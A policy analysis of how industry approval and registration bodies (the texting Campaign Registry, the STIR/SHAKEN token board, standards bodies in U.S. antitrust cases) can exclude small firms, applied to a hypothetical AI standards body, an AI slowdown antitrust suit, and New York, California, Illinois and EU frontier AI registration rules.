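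Access to these categories depends partly on the messaging company. Bandwidth doesn't support sole proprietors. Twilio warns that a business that registers as a sole proprietor will be rejected, and have to pay another fee and wait again, if the registry finds that it has a tax number. Since August 2025, newly registered nonprofits have also had to confirm their identity by email, as publicly traded companies do, because the registry is trying to stop impersonation (Zoho's *Attention*). That is a reasonable precaution and probably a minor nuisance for most charities.

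### Delays, rejections and complaints

The effect of delays is harder to establish than the fees. Shankaran, the founder of a software company called CallSphere, estimates that an ambiguous filing spends one to four weeks in the carriers' review queue, and says a business's tax number must be at least 15 days old. This is one vendor's estimate, from a blog that advertises its services. There seem to be no public figures for average approval times or for the share of applicants rejected, so it is unclear whether small senders are rejected more often than large ones.

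The harshest evidence consists of complaints published by TCPAWorld, a legal blog that was backing a petition against the carriers at the time. *The ultimate consequence* (2025) describes a small business whose owner said it closed after five successful years because it couldn't get access to ten-digit texting. The same post describes an aggregator that refused to submit a political campaign for approval because its message was "polarizing." *CONCERNS OVER TCR FLOW IN* (2025) quotes another sender's difficulties with the registry and with Campaign Verify, a service that checks political senders. TCPAWorld had an incentive to choose the worst cases, and one owner's explanation for a failed business isn't strong evidence.

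The story about the aggregator still matters because it describes a kind of exclusion that rejection counts would miss. If aggregators fear trouble over rejected campaigns, they will turn away customers whose campaigns might be rejected, and the registry will never receive those applications. A cloud company that hosted AI models could also turn away a startup whose registration looked uncertain.

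### Appeals and supervision

A sender can appeal a failed identity check or a vetting score for $11, and its messaging company files the appeal with supporting documents. Score appeals appear on the price list under Aegis, one of the firms that give the scores, so Aegis apparently reviews its own work. The list has no appeal for a rejected campaign. The sender can presumably correct the campaign and resubmit it, for $15 each time if it uses Bandwidth.

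No independent body hears the case after that. The FCC has rules on blocking illegal texts, and an FCC fact sheet describes a requirement that carriers keep one contact point for senders whose texts they block by mistake. That probably doesn't help a sender who can't get registered in the first place. The remaining route is an antitrust complaint, as happened over eSIMs (the digital SIM cards built into phones), but a business with a $62.50 texting bill can't afford to bring one.

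Marketers and consumer groups have both asked the FCC to step in, but they want opposite things. In early 2025 R.E.A.C.H., a marketing industry group, petitioned it to ban the blocking of legal calls and texts and complained about the registry, which the petition's backers called "the biggest problem of all" in a National Law Review article. According to EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a coalition it belongs to asked the FCC to set minimum standards for campaign registries and to make carriers block every unregistered campaign that contains a link. TransNexus' *Comments on FCC's proposed robotext rules* reports that Campaign Verify proposed extending its vetting from political to commercial texts, which would have brought it many more paying customers.

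### Whether spam fell

The best argument for the registry would be a fall in spam, but nobody has shown one. The FCC received 14,000 complaints about unwanted texts in 2020 and 15,300 in 2021, the year the registry opened (FCC figures). This 9 percent rise is weak evidence of the registry's effect, because most senders had barely started to register and complaints also depend on how annoyed people are and whether they know where to complain. Quayle (2023) asserts in *Understanding TCR and Kaleyra* that spam was higher than before the registry and that some business traffic between carriers passed as personal texting and escaped the fees, but he gives no data for either claim.

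The consumer groups' request is more informative than either, because they wouldn't have asked for a ban on unregistered campaigns with links if carriers were already stopping them. The registry may still have made senders easier to trace, which was the carriers' stated purpose. But a fraudster who uses stolen identities or ordinary personal phones has no reason to register, so most of the work of registering falls on senders who were willing to identify themselves.

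### Who may sign a telephone call

Caller-identity authentication deals with a different fraud, in which callers falsify, or "spoof," the number on the recipient's screen. Under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it can't vouch for either. The receiving carrier checks the signature, and investigators can use it to trace the call.

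To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate, which it can get only after obtaining a token. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who qualifies. A contractor, iconectiv, checks applicants against the board's rules. As of April 2026, 11 approved companies issued certificates. More than 2,200 providers take part, according to *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026).

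ATIS, one of ACTA's two sponsors, set up the board in 2019 under a plan that an FCC advisory council had approved. Trade associations appoint most of the twelve members, and small cable, small rural telephone and small wireless companies have separate seats. AT&T and Comcast hold seats as founders, and Google has the at-large seat. Small firms are therefore represented on the board, whereas the brokers whom the NASD's trading committees disciplined were not represented on those committees.

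Later in 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required voice carriers to use the standard on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. From then on, a private board's decision about a token could determine whether a carrier was able to obey federal law.

### The rule small carriers could not meet

Under STI-GA (2020), a carrier could get a token only if it had filed its revenue form with the FCC, had a company number, and had direct access to telephone numbers from the national administrators. Many small internet-telephone companies failed the last requirement because they rent their numbers from wholesalers. TransNexus' *STI Governance Authority changes SPC policy start date* calls this requirement a stumbling block that kept such companies from getting certificates.

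There is no sign that the board intended to shut out companies without direct access to numbers. Requiring that access looks like a sensible test of whether a company is a real carrier, but large carriers already operate that way, and the companies that failed the test had a different business model. An AI body could make the same mistake by demanding original training records from companies that adapt others' models.

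The FCC prevented the rule from doing much damage. In September 2020 it extended the legal deadline for carriers that couldn't get a token until they could. In November the board announced that it would replace the third condition with a filing in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. The change took effect in May 2021, once the database existed and about six weeks before the general legal deadline. The faulty rule lasted a little over a year and never put a small carrier in breach of the law, whereas the small brokers the NASD targeted waited eight years for their settlement.

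Some carriers may still be shut out. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) found 105 filings, or 1.13 percent of the database, from carriers claiming that they couldn't get a token. Many didn't explain why. None of these carriers defended the exemption when the FCC asked for comments, although very small firms often don't follow such proceedings.

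The FCC also gave carriers with up to 100,000 lines two extra years to adopt the standard. It later cut this to one year for small carriers without their own networks, because it thought they were likely to be the source of illegal robocalls.

### Fees, time and secrecy

The annual fee in STI-GA's *Policy Decision 005* (2025) is

fee = 0.00002705 × revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500

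Carriers that report less than about $16.6 million in revenue to the FCC pay the minimum fee, and those that report more than about $3.6 billion pay the maximum. A carrier with revenue of $1 million pays $450, or 0.045 percent, and one with $1 billion pays $27,050, or 0.0027 percent. The small carrier's rate is about 17 times as high, but the sum is trivial for any company able to run a telephone service. In 2020 the minimum was $825 and the maximum $240,000, so the largest carriers have had the bigger reduction. The fee isn't prorated, so a company that joins in November pays for all twelve months.

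Applicants can expect an answer in two to three business days, according to iconectiv's *Secure Telephone Identity (STI) Service Provider Methods and Procedures* (2026). The administrator can decide quickly because it only has to check documents. It may use a carrier's revenue figures only to set that carrier's fee, and can't share them with ATIS or its members. Text senders and their messaging companies would probably like the same assurance from Tata.

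### What the FCC does and doesn't control

A carrier that loses its token can appeal within STI-GA, with a hearing before a panel, and since 2021 it has been able to take the case on to the FCC. Under the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Review of Governance Authority Decision to Revoke an SPC Token*, the carrier isn't in breach of the signing requirement until an FCC bureau has decided against it. No carrier had appealed by May 2026, which could mean that the board behaves fairly, but the board has also revoked very few tokens.

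The FCC now thinks the board is too lenient. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (FCC, 2026) reports that STI-GA had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only from carriers that hadn't paid or hadn't supplied revenue data. STI-GA disputes this. It says that state attorneys general brought it eight cases, and that it permanently removed one carrier, suspended another and then removed it after the FCC had acted, and got the other six to fix their mistakes.

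Carriers have been giving A grades too freely. Data from Transaction Network Services, a call-analysis company, show that in early 2025 some of the biggest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave it to 57 percent. The figures come from one company with services to sell, but they suggest that stricter rules would fall mainly on smaller carriers for a legitimate reason.

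In May 2026 the FCC proposed that the STI-GA board investigate applicants and refuse a token to any carrier it had reason to think "unlikely to comply." STI-GA objected that its members would have to predict their own competitors' behavior, and that a company could damage a rival just by making an allegation, which is also why it refuses anonymous complaints. Its motives are partly selfish, since its twelve volunteers meet twice a month and fear antitrust suits, and it asked for legal protection if the FCC went ahead. But the objection is sound, and few industry bodies argue in public that they shouldn't have the power to exclude. STI-GA would rather keep to fixed criteria and leave enforcement to the FCC, as ACTA does for telephone equipment.

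The board also argues that the FCC has no authority over it, because Congress gave the agency power over carriers, not over a standards group. If a court agreed, the FCC would still control the law that carriers must obey, the database they must join and the exemptions it grants. These protected small carriers in 2020, but The Campaign Registry's customers have none of them. No statute makes those customers register, so no agency had to consider what would happen to the ones who couldn't.

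Two other FCC proposals from 2026 would together make a token a requirement for placing calls. One would forbid carriers to accept unsigned calls from internet-based networks, and the other would repeal the exemption for carriers that can't get a token. Carriers that lose a token can already appeal, but applicants that never got one can't, and the FCC has only asked whether it should extend that right to them.

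## Industry approval bodies before the antitrust authorities

When an unsupervised industry body turns away a small firm, the firm has no agency to appeal to, so it has to rely on antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a victim can sue for three times its losses. In four well-known cases, about gas burners, boiler parts, plastic tubing and teeth whitening, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against competitors who had used an approval process to keep someone out. These cases aren't a representative sample, because most firms in that position can't pay for a lawsuit that takes years.

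### A gas burner without a seal

The American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety, usefulness and durability and gave a seal of approval to those that met its criteria. Gas distributors such as Peoples Gas belonged to the association and refused to supply gas for burners without the seal (Whittemore, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas & Coke Co*). Radiant Burners, whose ceramic gas burner twice failed to win the seal, sued the association and ten of its members. It alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them (U.S. Supreme Court, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co*, 1961).

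The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because Radiant hadn't shown any harm to the public, which could still buy other burners. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas is unlawful by its nature, even if the victim is one merchant whose ruin makes little difference to the economy. The Court decided only that the complaint could go forward, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone rigged the tests.

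Radiant would have lost some customers for lack of the seal, but its burner was useless without gas. An AI startup would be in much the same position if several cloud companies agreed not to run models that a standards body hadn't certified. If one cloud company made that choice on its own, the startup would have a much weaker case, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

Courts have since become slower to condemn such refusals outright. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two standards they use. Under the *per se* rule, courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, usually without considering justifications. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

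The Supreme Court moved many exclusion cases into the second group with *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court said that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Gas would meet that test, but an AI certificate would meet it only if hosts or large customers required one.

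### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers that most American states had written into law by the 1970s. One part of the code covers devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay and won an important customer in 1971.

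A McDonnell & Miller vice president sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply. As the rules required, ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME issued a correction, but Hydrolevel's sales continued to suffer.

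In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on an ASME committee had helped a manufacturer discredit a competitor's product by issuing a misleading letter in the society's name. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the society had gained nothing and its leaders hadn't known of the scheme. The volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers believed the letter because they trusted the society. The majority reasoned that a standards body that has to pay for such abuses will take more care to prevent them.

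In Hydrolevel's case, one person with an interest in the outcome answered one technical question. ASME held no vote and never refused Hydrolevel anything. An AI standards body would have to answer many such questions, for example whether a startup's testing counts as "appropriate." If the person answering works for a competitor, the startup would face the same problem as Hydrolevel. But it could sue the body as well as that person's employer, so it would at least have a defendant able to pay damages.

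### A packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and many insurers and electricians follow it even where it is not law. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic tubing for electrical wires proposed that the code permit the tubing. Expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

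Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They paid the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made the plastic tubing, appealed to the association's board, which let the result stand because the steel companies had not broken any of its rules.

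A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube claimed immunity under the principle that also protected the coal operators' lobbying in *Pennington*, which lets companies ask the government for a law that will ruin their competitors. It argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, since governments routinely adopted the code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake, and those members were neither elected nor accountable to the public.

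The Court acknowledged that private standards can help buyers, as long as they are based on expert judgment and the procedures stop members with an economic interest from biasing the result. The ruling is therefore useful to well-run standards bodies as well as to the firms they might exclude.

Indian Head's award covered only the sales it lost because buyers followed the code voluntarily, not those it lost because governments had made the code law. An AI startup shut out by the purchasing habits of hospitals and banks could claim for those losses, but it might recover nothing if Congress wrote the same test into a statute.

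### Dentists and teeth whitening

State governments are largely immune from antitrust law when they regulate, and they often delegate that work to a board of practitioners. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s beauticians and shopping mall kiosks began offering teeth whitening for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, which most of them did.

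In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board claimed the state's immunity from antitrust law after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against it. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in that market. It must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to reverse or change them, and a power it never uses doesn't count.

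The dentists' letters seem to raise the same problem as Hydrolevel, except that they came from a state agency. Only a court could order the teeth whiteners to stop, but small businesses obeyed the board anyway. This is probably the most common way for an approval body to exclude people, because someone running a kiosk has little to gain from arguing with a state agency.

If a state required AI developers to have a SAFA certificate, the same test would apply, and SAFA as planned would fail because it has no supervisor. Without a state law backing it, SAFA couldn't claim this immunity.

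### The mobile operators and the eSIM

The Justice Department also reviews standards bodies without going to court. In November 2019 it published a letter to the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, about the standard for eSIMs. An eSIM lets customers change networks by downloading a new profile instead of replacing a plastic card. Operators had a good reason to want some control over eSIMs, because they make it easier for customers to leave.

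Under the GSMA's old process, the operators dominated approval of the standard. Phone makers could take part in the technical work but could not outvote them. The Department's investigation found that the operators used this advantage to add terms that limited competition among themselves. One term stopped a phone from using eSIM profiles from more than one operator at the same time, which made it harder to design a phone that would switch to whichever network was better or cheaper.

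The GSMA agreed to change its procedures. Companies that weren't operators gained a larger role in drafting standards and a real vote on approving them, so the operators could no longer pass a standard by themselves. Members who objected to a decision could appeal. The Department replied that it did not currently intend to sue, but warned that it would watch how the GSMA used the new process and could still act if the operators used it to harm competition.

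A letter of this kind commits the Department only to its current view of a plan it hasn't seen in operation. The eSIM case is also less encouraging for small firms than it seems. The operators outvoted companies that included phone makers with enormous sales and many lawyers, and the harm reached nearly everyone who owned a phone. Officials would have less reason to spend a year investigating on behalf of a startup with thirty employees.

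### What a refused developer would have to prove

Suppose SAFA refused a certificate to a startup, and several of its members then declined to host the startup's model. If the startup could prove that they had agreed to do so, and that it had nowhere else to go, it could argue for the harsher treatment Radiant Burners received. More likely a court would use the rule of reason, which runs in three steps:

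1. The startup shows that the refusal harmed competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice for customers.
2. SAFA gives a reason that benefits competition, such as helping buyers tell safe models from dangerous ones.
3. The startup shows that SAFA could have achieved the same benefit in a way that excluded fewer firms.

Most startups would struggle with the first step, which is to prove that customers were worse off, not just that the startup lost business. The early ruling in *Radiant Burners* did not require such proof, and the move to the rule of reason has made these cases much harder for small plaintiffs.

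The second step limits the safety arguments SAFA could make. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. SAFA could therefore defend a biological-weapons test by arguing that buyers want the information, but it could not defend a refusal by arguing that the world would be safer with fewer developers, even if its founders sincerely believed that.

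In *Northwest Wholesale*, the Court said that antitrust law doesn't itself require a hearing, and that even a perfect hearing can't save an agreement that is otherwise illegal. But fair procedure is useful evidence. Published criteria, reviewers with no stake in the result and written reasons all make it easier to believe that a refusal was about the product. Secret criteria and a competitor on the panel suggest that it wasn't. They also help the startup at the third step, since it can point to a fairer process that would have served safety just as well.

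Procedure mattered more in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone wires to a Texas dealer. It argued that its duty under federal law to police its members protected it from an antitrust suit. The Supreme Court held that the exchange couldn't claim that protection because it had given the dealer no notice or hearing and had refused to explain its decision.

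Supervision can also hurt an excluded firm. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them and had been using it. If Congress put SAFA under the SEC, an excluded startup could appeal to the SEC but might lose its antitrust claim. That would be a good trade for the startup if the SEC supervised SAFA attentively, but if it deferred as readily as it did to the NASD before 1993, the startup could be left with neither a useful appeal nor an antitrust claim.

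### The slowdown lawsuit

The first antitrust case over the laboratories' joint work on safety alleges harm to customers, not to excluded developers. Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, in federal court in California on September 18, 2026. The single claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve less than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

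The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress. The plaintiffs allege that Musk publicly agreed with it within about an hour. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported it the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected any product, since models take months to develop.

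The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay isn't agreeing to do something. Unexplained silence among competitors can mean a conspiracy, but executives often make public statements to express an opinion or seek favourable coverage. The plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's confirmation that the companies had been working together for several weeks. That shows joint work, but setting up a standards body isn't obviously an agreement to slow down.

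Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs use both remarks to show that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Asking the government for a waiver is lawful lobbying, but in *Pennington* the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show an agreement's purpose.

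The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they don't object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption. Stan notes that they don't call the safety concerns fake.

As of Levine's last update, on October 3, the companies had received the complaint but hadn't answered it. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23. The court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the four to sue on behalf of other subscribers.

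A slowdown that bound only the leading developers would probably help smaller ones by giving them time to catch up. Smaller developers would therefore find it hard to sue over one, since antitrust law doesn't compensate a company for facing weaker competition. They would have a claim if the leaders extended the slowdown to them, for instance by refusing computing power to any startup that trained a model above an agreed size.

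Felstead considers an intermediate arrangement in which every laboratory hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause some of its work if the auditor finds dangerous abilities in any laboratory's model. He thinks that objective tests and an independent auditor might persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but that the arrangement could still look like an agreement to restrict output. A startup would have to pause work on its only model if a much larger company's model failed.

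### The waiver debate

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but the companies may have asked officials for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani.

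Some senators were more receptive and tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

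In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought existing law could accommodate an effective standards body. A third feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and that they would be harder to withdraw than guidance. The answers are anonymous excerpts and the question was about slowing down, so they are only indirect evidence of what the panel would think of a register.

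A company can seek guidance by asking the Justice Department for a letter like the GSMA's. The Department and the FTC can also publish general guidelines. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and are now revising them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the old guidelines, the agencies generally promised not to challenge collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Felstead doubts that the limit would have helped the leading laboratories, but a dozen startups sharing the cost of safety tests might well have qualified. If the new guidelines include a similar promise, small developers could benefit more from them than the companies that asked for a waiver.

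Neither kind of guidance stops a private lawsuit, which leaves the laboratories at risk but protects anyone they exclude. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards organization's work on standards, and an organization that notifies the government pays only actual damages if it loses, not triple. To qualify, the organization must have open and balanced procedures and a right of appeal, so SAFA would have a legal incentive to adopt the protections that smaller developers want. The law doesn't protect competitors who take part in the organization's work, so a founder who manipulated a standard could still owe triple damages.

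### What an exemption would take from an excluded developer

The main loss would be the ability to bring a private lawsuit. Suppose a startup loses $3 million in profit after an unfair refusal. It has a 30 percent chance of winning in court, and its lawyers cost $1.5 million, which the other side must repay if the startup wins. Antitrust cases often cost far more.

| | Triple damages | Actual damages only | Full exemption |
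|---|---|---|---|
| Award if it wins | $9 million | $3 million | none |
| Average award (30% chance) | $2.7 million | $0.9 million | none |
| Average legal cost it can't recover | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | no case to bring |
| Average result of suing | gain of $1.65 million | loss of $0.15 million | none |

A startup that was refused registration would sue if it could win triple damages, and that prospect would make a standards body more careful. The startup would probably let the matter drop if it could recover only actual damages. An antitrust exemption would rule out the suit entirely, and the startup would lose its chance to obtain internal emails from the body's founders, which can be the only way to find out why it was refused.

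How much protection excluded developers kept would depend on the exemption's wording. Felstead quotes a 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if its purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate the risk. The government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but an excluded developer would have to persuade officials to act on its behalf.

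The draft seems aimed at laboratories that warn each other about dangerous abilities, which is hard to object to. Refusing to host a startup's model would not obviously count as exchanging information, but McDonnell & Miller's letter was also information about a safety risk. If a founder's employee told cloud companies that a startup's model was unsafe, the founder would claim the exemption, and the startup would have to prove that the real purpose was to hurt a competitor. Hydrolevel could prove this only because the same people had written both the question and the answer.

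Congress could avoid most of this by protecting the exchange of test results and incident reports while leaving decisions about membership, certificates and hosting under ordinary antitrust law. The 2015 cybersecurity law that Felstead treats as a model similarly protected companies that shared warnings about attacks, but did not permit them to organize boycotts or exchange customer lists.

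## Registration run by governments, and what compliance costs an AI developer

Some governments have started registering AI developers themselves. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the developers it covers have until January 1 to sign up. Few will have to, because New York requires registration only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will do the same. The European Union and China set no such minimum, so small developers there are more likely to have to file something.

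### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. A frontier startup controlled by Google would therefore count as large even if it had no revenue of its own.

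Only large frontier developers have to register. From January they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give mostly the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A company renews it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. This is registration rather than licensing, because the section gives officials no power to turn down a developer that files truthfully and pays its share of the costs. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

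Large frontier developers also pay for the office that runs the register, in "pro rata" shares. The statute doesn't say whether the shares are equal or based on revenue. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten companies register. With equal shares, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold and a negligible percentage for Google. Shares based on revenue would cost the smaller company far less. Developers below the threshold pay nothing either way.

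Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and summarize their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A frontier developer below the revenue line has far fewer duties. When it releases a model, it must publish seven facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, which can go in the model card that usually accompanies a release. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and warn the police or another authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a company with thirty employees needs someone who can be reached at weekends.

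The Act's main fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clause that sets them covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but no stated fine for ignoring them. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research. Universities elsewhere are not, though few could pay for 10^26 FLOP of compute.

Companies that adapt other people's models can be less certain whether the rules cover them. The FLOP count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), so a startup's lightly retrained model can count as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which should exclude the startup.

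Another clause allows a penalty against "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without a current filing. Read literally, it could apply to a startup running an open-weight model whose foreign developer never registered. More likely, officials can penalize only a company that had a duty to file, since the daily penalty runs for as long as "the entity fails to file." The office can make rules, and clarifying this point early would help small companies.

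Nobody can yet say whether the RAISE Act holds smaller developers back, because it hasn't taken effect, but its design makes that unlikely. DIGIT, the office in charge, is new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that its first full-time employee, announced in September, came from a compliance job at an AI security company. The state's attorney general added a separate enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The federal government may try to block the Act, since President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

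Some New York legislators want to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a bill from the end of October, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. The spending test is meant to catch well-funded companies that haven't released a product, which the revenue test misses. It would cover such a company with two hundred employees, but hardly a small developer in the ordinary sense. The covered companies would report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and examiners licensed by the state would evaluate their safety practices. DIGIT could also limit the computing they use. These requirements would be much closer to licensing than the form the companies fill in now.

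### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same two tiers as New York's law but no register. Frontier developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A startup with a frontier model and revenue of $200 million therefore has to publish the seven facts but doesn't have to write a framework.

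Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. The final version's expensive duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which makes it a poor way to raise a startup's costs. So a wish to burden smaller competitors, which the coal operators' example might lead readers to suspect, doesn't explain Anthropic's support for that version.

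The vetoed bill that came before it, SB 1047, would have been much harder on a well-funded startup. It covered models that used 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and the analysis mentions no revenue test. Developers would have needed outside auditors and the ability to shut a model down completely. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Startups may have welcomed the veto, but this objection is a reason to regulate them.

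Smaller developers could lose their exemption from California's SB 53. From January 2027 the state's technology department must advise legislators every year on whether to redefine who is covered, and it can recommend tests based on a model's abilities instead of computing or revenue. Only the legislature can change the exemption. SB 53 also starts planning for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give researchers and smaller developers cheaper access to computing if the state ever funds it.

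Illinois passed its version, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement there from January 1, 2027, renew it every year and pay a share of the agency's costs. Smaller frontier developers publish the same seven facts as in New York and California, so one document should work for all three states.

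Starting in 2028, large frontier developers face a new compulsory annual audit. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has only 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Both conditions are sensible, but they reduce the number of possible auditors.

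### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities," according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users or the size of its dataset.

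Notification obliges the provider to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A French startup with 50 employees and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google.

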